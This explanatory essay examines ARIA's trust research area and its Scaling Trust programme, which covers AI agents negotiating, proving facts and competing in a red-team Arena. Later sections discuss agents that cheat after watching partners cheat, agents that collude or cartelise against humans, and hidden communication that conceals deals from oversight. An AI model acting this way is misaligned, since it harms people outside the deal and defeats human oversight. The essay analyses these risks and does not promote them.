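1. **Enrolment:** The factory sends the new chip many challenges. Each challenge selects pairs of circuits to race, and the factory records the winners as a string of 0s and 1s.
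2. **Challenge:** When the chip reaches a buyer, the factory picks a challenge that it has not used since enrolment and sends it to the chip.
3. **Response:** The chip runs the races and returns the results.
4. **Check:** The factory compares the response with its record. It then deletes that challenge so that nobody can replay the answer.

The match will not be perfect, because heat and age change the circuits slightly. Suppose a response has 128 bits, of which a genuine chip typically gets 6 wrong and an unrelated chip about 64. If the factory accepts up to 20 errors, it will almost never reject the genuine chip, and an unrelated chip has less than one chance in a trillion of passing.

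Attackers can produce correct responses without relying on chance. With some designs, someone who has collected enough challenges and responses can train a model to predict the rest. Someone who steals the factory's records can look up the responses. A fake device can forward the challenge to the genuine chip elsewhere and return its response. Obadia writes that the fingerprint guards against physical tampering, but it does so only if the tampering changes the circuits that the test measures.

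### A signed reading can be false

A temperature sensor in a crate of vaccines can sign its readings. The signature on a reading shows that someone with the sensor's key sent it and that nobody changed it on the way. If the driver puts the sensor in a small refrigerator and leaves the crate in the sun, the signature will still be valid. A zero-knowledge proof that every reading was below 8°C will also be valid, and the chip's fingerprint will match.

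Physical methods can narrow this gap. A seal with its own fingerprint could reveal that someone had removed the sensor, and a DNA marker mixed into the vaccine could show where it came from. Neither would measure the vaccine's temperature. In his diagram of possible technologies, Obadia treats this part of the problem as open, putting question marks after "Tamper-proof sensors" and "Verifiable GPS".

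In a work on ARIA's source list, Glaser and colleagues proposed a way for inspectors to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. The inspectors send neutrons through the warhead to a set of detectors. Beforehand, the warhead's owner secretly loads each detector with a count that complements the one a genuine warhead would produce. If a genuine warhead would add 300 to one detector, the owner loads 700, so the total is 1,000, as it is at every other detector. A fake with a different structure gives uneven totals. The owner could load counts to suit a fake, so the inspectors also test a warhead they already accept as real, and they choose at random which set of detectors to use on each warhead.

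Here, unlike with the vaccine sensor, the proof comes from the object itself instead of someone's report about it. But the method needs a warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, detectors that both sides trust, and inspectors in the room. These would be hard to arrange for an ordinary delivery.

Obadia acknowledges in one sentence that physical systems are "hard to formalise" and their connection to digital ones is "hard to secure". Obadia gives this as a reason the area is underexplored, and so a good one for ARIA to fund. It is also the main reason to doubt the second belief, because a proof needs an exact model, which exists for a particle of light but not for a delivery driver.

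Formal methods have already protected some physical machines. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, once led a DARPA programme on secure vehicle software. In a 2017 demonstration, the software stopped hackers from attacking an unmanned helicopter in flight, according to The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026). This is good evidence that formal reasoning can secure the software inside a machine, but weaker evidence for Obadia's larger claim, because secure flight software can still act on a false sensor reading.

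### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

Obadia's suggestion of replacing mathematical assumptions with physical ones looks more attractive if the mathematical ones fail. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that some had failed (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company, working separately, had found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

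Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. It saw no immediate threat. About 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. According to the joint statement, the new weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

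In November, Anthropic shared a separate quantum attack on the type of mathematical problem that several of those standards rely on. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, concluded that the attack would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The attack still matters because it suggests that larger versions of the standards would gain security much more slowly than experts had thought. The group expected improvements to the attack and recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems so that operators can quickly replace a broken scheme.

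The December discovery therefore supports Obadia's premise that mathematical assumptions can fail, but it does not show that anyone needs physical assumptions instead. For now, the remedy is different mathematics, which operators can often install as a software update, whereas a flaw in a chip's fingerprint may mean replacing the chip. The discovery also does not affect the vaccine sensor example, since the sensor's readings would be false even if the signature were unbreakable.

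Physical assumptions would matter much more if AI broke most of the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), allows for that possibility but thinks AI's codebreaking ability has arrived at a very good time, because the world is already changing its cryptographic algorithms. If AI did break those problems, quantum key distribution could still create new keys for people who already shared a short secret.

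The year's discoveries also bear on the third belief, that AI could write protocols on demand. In the joint statement, the companies say that cryptographic "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". A protocol that an AI has just written for one delivery has not yet been tested in this way. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme designed by specialists. An AI could reduce the risk by assembling well-tested parts and checking its own proofs by computer, or by having other AIs attack the result first. Those checks would still miss anything the protocol's model left out, such as the driver's refrigerator.

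### What came from blockchains

The 2025 document never mentions Flashbots or MEV. However, its diagram lists "Consensus", the process by which computers agree on a shared ledger, as an existing building block of digital trust, and blockchains as one of the results. Of the 55 sources, two are essays by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and one is an introduction to programmable cryptography by 0xPARC, a research group with close ties to Ethereum. Five others are DARPA programmes, and 30 are under the headings "Nature cryptography?" and "Programmable reality".

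Obadia's central promise in the document is that formal security "enables cooperation amongst untrusted parties and increases competition", which is also the usual promise of a blockchain. Flashbots had wanted secure hardware or computation on hidden data since 2020, to stop miners from copying traders' strategies. Obadia's work there plausibly shaped the choice of tools, but the document does not mention this connection, and zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation date from the 1980s. Another link to blockchains is the team's external technical adviser, Nicola Greco, who used to lead cryptography research at Protocol Labs, the company behind the Filecoin blockchain.

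"Trust overhead" closely resembles α in *Unity is Strength*, the cost that can stop two sequencers from working together even when both would gain, though this is also an inference. In 2021, Obadia and colleagues were writing about collusion and worried about what would happen when α was low. The 2025 document treats lower trust overhead as purely good. Obadia doesn't discuss the fact that a tool that lets strangers cooperate safely would also help companies fix prices.

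### The 2026 version

ARIA published version 2, by Obadia and Nora Ammann, on 3 August 2026. The abstract now begins "Trust is becoming the bottleneck to collective flourishing" and calls for "scientific, technological, and institutional building blocks that let humans and machines thrive together". The 2025 abstract was about software reaching into the physical world and the trillion-pound markets that would follow. The new one omits both and adds institutions.

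The change probably resulted largely from a merger. That month ARIA reduced its 14 opportunity spaces to seven, and The Sociable reports that Trust Everything, Everywhere absorbed two others, Mathematics for Safe AI and Collective Flourishing. Wheeler (2025) had defined Collective Flourishing around tools that help people deliberate and choose a future together, and ARIA states that the combined space retains Collective Flourishing's full remit.

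The Sociable also quotes a new aim, to "resist the slide toward monoculture, centralised control or conflict". Obadia had warned about centralisation when leaving Flashbots, but the phrase cannot safely be traced to blockchains because there were two authors and three areas were merged. The physical ambitions may also have survived, since the article mentions "verifiable CRISPR" and secure communication between brains, both of which were in the 2025 diagram.

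## The Scaling Trust programme for AI agents

Obadia's 2025 outline of the funding area ranged from encrypted computation to DNA. The programme that followed focuses on how AI agents working for different people can deal with one another safely. ARIA published version 1.0 of the programme thesis, its public argument for the programme, on 17 November 2025. Obadia wrote it with the team's adviser, Nicola Greco. ARIA released version 2.0 with its first call for applications on 10 February 2026, keeping the argument but changing some of the plans.

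### Cheap deals without a middleman

Obadia and Greco argue that AI is greatly reducing transaction costs, the economists' term for the effort of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and making sure everyone keeps to them. They argue that this will make possible deals that were never worth the trouble. In one of their examples, taken from an essay by Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, a delivery van's agent pays residents' agents for the pollution the van brings into their street.

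Suppose the route saves the delivery company £3 and does 2p of harm to each of 50 households, or £1 in total. The company could compensate every household and still be £2 better off. But if each household spent a minute on the deal and valued that minute at 20p, the bargaining would cost £10. So the council either closes the street or lets every van through. If agents could do the bargaining for a fraction of a penny, the deal would be worth making.

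In the thesis, Obadia and Greco also say they want many agents, each holding one user's private information, instead of an "all-powerful, all-knowing AI". They expect that without new infrastructure, two agents would deal through a platform that sets the rules, charges fees and sees everything. They therefore want agents to be able to make binding contracts directly with each other. They use "contract" broadly, to include a security protocol that doesn't involve a court.

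This leaves out some of what platforms do for their fees. A platform can refund a cheated customer, reverse a mistaken payment or ban a fraudster, and agents dealing directly with each other would need another way to do these things. In version 1.0, Obadia and Greco said that recourse required identity for agents, but they included identity in a list of topics they did not expect to fund. Version 2.0 drops the list and leaves the programme's limits to be set in the funding calls.

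For low-stakes deals, the thesis recommends secure hardware, which is practical now but has weaker guarantees. Programmable cryptography suits high-stakes deals that are simple enough, or valuable enough, to justify the extra computation. The thesis credits uses in the cryptocurrency industry and adoption by large technology companies with driving progress in this kind of cryptography. It also cites three works on secure hardware by Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots, whom it thanks for contributing.

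### Proving one fact about a health record

One application in version 2.0 is letting a researcher check something about a patient's health record without seeing the record. The thesis divides an agent's work into four components. The details below are invented to show how the components would fit together.

1. **Requirement gathering:** A patient tells their agent that they want to help with diabetes research but keep their records private. The agent asks what they mean by private, then writes a security policy: the researcher may learn only whether the latest blood sugar reading is above 48, and may ask only once.
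2. **Negotiation:** The researcher's agent asks for the exact reading and the patient's age. The two agents settle on the yes-or-no answer and a ten-year age band, if the patient's policy allows that much. The result is a shared policy.
3. **Security reasoner:** This component first describes an ideal version of the deal, in which a trusted clerk reads the record and announces only the agreed facts. It then replaces the clerk with cryptography, here a zero-knowledge proof about a record that the hospital has signed, and writes the code.
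4. **Report:** The agent tells the patient what the researcher learned and supplies evidence that both agents followed the protocol.

The limit of one question matters because several answers together can give away the reading. If the reading can take 128 whole-number values, seven yes-or-no questions with different thresholds are enough to find it exactly, since 2⁷ = 128. Each proof would be valid and would reveal only one answer. An agent that overlooked this when writing the policy would leak the secret even though the cryptography was never broken.

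In version 1.0 the agent chose its security approach and then negotiated. In version 2.0 it negotiates first, which is sensible because the protocol has to satisfy both users' policies. The programme expects to spend most on negotiation and the security reasoner, although in this example the most damaging mistake would come in the first step.

The thesis also grades an agent's ability to reason about security. The right-hand column applies each level to the health record:

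| Level | What the AI can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security assistant | Advise a human who makes the decisions | Suggest a zero-knowledge proof to the hospital's engineer |
| 2. Security orchestrator | Plan and carry out a task with known protocols and approved tools | Choose and set up a tested proof library |
| 3. Security engineer | Design and build complex protocols by itself | Design a protocol that combines records from several hospitals |
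| 4. Security researcher | Invent new cryptographic methods and find new kinds of weakness | Invent a way to prove a fact about a tissue sample |

In version 1.0, Obadia and Greco placed the AI of November 2025 at Level 1. They wanted to work on Level 2, which they thought was fairly achievable with existing technology, and Level 4, which they thought would probably need "radically new approaches". Version 2.0 keeps the scale but omits the estimate and the two targets. The estimate would have dated quickly. By December 2026, AI had helped find new weaknesses in cryptography that people were using, which is part of a Level 4 researcher's job. Designing a protocol without such weaknesses is a different task, and arguably harder to check.

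The research plan changed too. "Agentic game theory", which included using machine learning to find good strategies in complicated games, moved from a main topic to an appendix. "Generative security", the study of how agents could write protocols and prove them secure, replaced it as a main topic.

### The money and the three tracks

The programme has three tracks. The first is the Arena, for competitions between agents. The second pays for open-source tools, and the third for fundamental research. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) set out how it meant to divide the work, and ARIA had announced the first teams by October:

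| Track | Plan in February 2026 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | £8m initial prize pool, live by the fourth quarter of 2026 | Opening planned for early 2027 |
| Tooling | 4 to 6 teams with £200,000 to £2m per project | 7 projects |
| Fundamental research | 3 research centres with about £2m to £3m each, plus 4 to 12 smaller teams | 2 teams |

Tooling has therefore started faster than theory. The tooling projects include a security reasoner led by Tariq Elahi at the University of Edinburgh, and tools for auditing cryptographic protocols led by Peter Gilbert at the RDI Foundation. Amanda Prorok's team at the University of Cambridge is embedding watermarks in robots' movements, so that an observer could check which control policy a robot is following. Matta, a manufacturing AI company, is supplying data from automated production.

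One theory team is investigating whether confidentiality can be built into an AI model. The other is working on "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. For the health record, such a proof could mean the patient doesn't have to trust the agent's reasoning, but only for questions where a correct answer is precisely defined.

ARIA now accepts applications for both tracks continuously and still advertises the three research centres. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October as the first cut-off and 30 November as the date applicants will hear the result.

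ARIA ran a separate search for a company or group to build the Arena. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), published on 25 March, set aside about £10m for up to three years, starting with a 12-month contract. The planned prizes were £250,000 a quarter, shared among the active challenges, and £1m for the winner of each season. If every season lasts a quarter, as the programme's roadmap suggests, the £8m prize pool would cover a little over six seasons.

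### How the Arena would test agents

In a challenge, each agent receives a task and a security policy, interacts with other agents and reports what it did. It gets one score for usefulness and another for security. Some teams enter as red teams, whose only goal is to make another agent break its policy. ARIA plans to enter its own agent and red team as baselines.

The two scores are necessary because an agent that never talks to anyone will never leak anything. In one proposed challenge, two agents hold private lists and earn points for finding the entries they share, but lose points if either learns anything else. Swapping the lists would complete the task but violate the policy. The best solution is a known technique called private set intersection, and the challenge tests whether the agents find it without a hint. In a common version, each agent scrambles its own entries with a secret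 key, then scrambles the other's already scrambled entries with the same key. The order of scrambling doesn't matter, so shared entries end up identical, while neither agent can read the rest.

An average security score could still mislead. An agent that keeps its policy in 99% of sessions has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 independent sessions without a breach. Its chances are worse against a determined red team, which can repeat any trick that works. The Arena would therefore need to report the worst failures as well as the average. The transcripts ARIA plans to publish would help outsiders find those failures.

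As of 1 December 2026, the competitions had not begun. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. It had planned to launch in autumn but now expects the Arena to go live in early 2027. Andon Labs already runs Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market for competing AI agents, which the request for proposals listed as related work.

The design has become more ambitious since March, when ARIA suggested starting with a digital Arena and adding simulations and robots later. ARIA now plans a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products. This is much closer to the deals described in the thesis, but it will be harder to tell why an agent won, because a profitable agent might have negotiated securely or just chosen a product that people wanted.

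### Contracts that agents write and enforce

Before the main funding began, ARIA paid for 14 short discovery projects, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, and held a demo day for the teams to present their findings. The projects included work by Kiran Gopinathan of Basis AI on formally verified coordination. Three of the discovery project leaders, Samuele Marro, Davide Crapis and Martin Kleppmann, now lead or co-lead tooling projects.

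Marro studied whether AI agents that do not trust each other can negotiate a binding contract. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro describes how the agents agree terms, write them as a smart contract and put it on a blockchain, which enforces them. Marro's team found that agents could already do this, and the next aim is to extend it from two agents to as many as a thousand.

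A small game shows why a contract might help. Two agents agree to exchange useful data, and each can keep the deal or cheat by sending rubbish. Suppose the contract takes a deposit of 3 from each, and gives a cheat's deposit to the other agent. The table shows what the first agent ends up with:

| First agent | Second agent | No contract | With deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the deal | Keeps the deal | 3 | 3 |
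| Cheats | Keeps the deal | 5 | 2 |
| Keeps the deal | Cheats | 0 | 3 |
| Cheats | Cheats | 1 | 1 |

Without the contract, each agent does better by cheating no matter what the other does, so both cheat and get 1. With deposits, each does better by keeping the deal, so both get 3.

Marro's claim that such enforcement systems "cannot be undermined" is too strong, because the code may have a bug and the contract needs correct information about who cheated. A blockchain can check whether a payment arrived on it, but it depends on someone's report to establish that data was rubbish or a parcel wasn't delivered. That report can be false, just like the vaccine sensor's readings.

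### Coordination with misaligned agents

Obadia and Greco say that a world of useful agents needs intelligence (agents capable of their tasks), alignment (agents that follow their users' preferences) and coordination (agents that can deal with others whose aims conflict with theirs). The programme concentrates on coordination. They believe they can "decouple" it from the other two and start work on it even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

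Obadia has continued to explain the programme in public. Matta's *Trust in the Physical World* describes an event where he spoke alongside other researchers on trust in robots and AI. Kairos.fm's podcast interview *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia*, released on 9 November 2026, covers, among other topics, what happens when agents have different interests.

The separation works well for protecting against the other party's agent. A good protocol assumes that the other party may do anything, so it makes no difference whether the researcher's agent is malicious, confused or following orders. In the health example, the zero-knowledge proof reveals the same single answer in every case. Security engineers have designed protocols this way for decades.

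It works much less well for the patient's agent, which reads the record and writes the policy. If that agent misunderstands the patient or has aims of its own, the cryptography will enforce the wrong policy. The thesis partly covers this risk under requirement gathering, where it includes the question of how to avoid losing control when an agent has the wrong goal. This is an alignment problem inside one of the programme's own components. In version 1.0, Obadia and Greco left the broader alignment problem to others, including ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA has since told applicants that tools for interpreting an agent's actions count as "reporting" and would be important, so the programme's boundary with alignment work is not strict.

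The hospital could solve part of the problem by keeping the record in secure hardware that answers one approved question and then locks. Even a hostile agent could then reveal only that answer. But the patient would have to approve the question, and the agent would lose much of the freedom to negotiate that made it useful.

A second difficulty is that agents may change one another's behaviour. An agent that follows the rules when working alone might start cheating after it sees a partner get away with it. If that happens, a developer cannot settle whether an agent is aligned before it starts dealing with others.

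A protocol can block a forbidden action whatever the agent's motives, but it can't stop cheating that its rules don't cover. The Arena could pair the same agent with honest partners in one session and cheating partners in another to test whether cheating spreads.

### The risks the thesis admits

Obadia and Greco warn that teaching agents cryptography may help them "collude and cartelise against humans". In the deposit game, if the two agents are sellers and "keeping the deal" means charging customers a high price, the same contract makes price-fixing stable. As in the 2021 work on sequencers, collusion becomes more profitable when trust is easier to establish, and here it harms people outside the contract.

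The thesis lists hidden communication, which conceals the nature of a deal from oversight, among the new abilities that could give agents an "AI advantage". Hidden communication may have legitimate uses, such as protecting a negotiation from a spying rival, but the thesis does not explain how a regulator could distinguish them from its use by a cartel.

The planned safeguards are mainly rules for the programme itself. Obadia and Greco propose an oversight board, with members from universities, industry and civil society, to decide on changes to the challenges. Under the later request for proposals, a safety committee gives independent opinions, but ARIA remains responsible for choosing challenges. This gives outsiders less power than they would have had under the original proposal.

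If agents can verify more physical events, they can also watch people more closely. The thesis would ban Arena uses that could encourage surveillance and forbid agents there from inferring anything from biometric data. Those rules would not bind someone who later downloads the tools, which grant holders must normally release under permissive open-source licences. Prize winners must also publish their agents. Openness lets defenders inspect the code, but criminals could also use a successful red-team agent, so Obadia and Greco allow for delays and exceptions on safety grounds.

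They also acknowledge a more basic objection. Some AI safety researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in a paper the thesis cites, want AI that advises people without acting for them. Obadia and Greco reply that agents are coming anyway and will need secure infrastructure, and that the two views "are not necessarily opposed".

The two views are compatible in the case of the health record, because an AI adviser could draft the policy and explain the proof, and the patient could decide whether to send it. They conflict in the case of the delivery van, because asking 50 households to approve a 2p payment brings back the effort that the agents were supposed to remove. One of the programme's measures of success is that agents handle major interactions without regular human intervention, which would remove people even from deals large enough to be worth their time.
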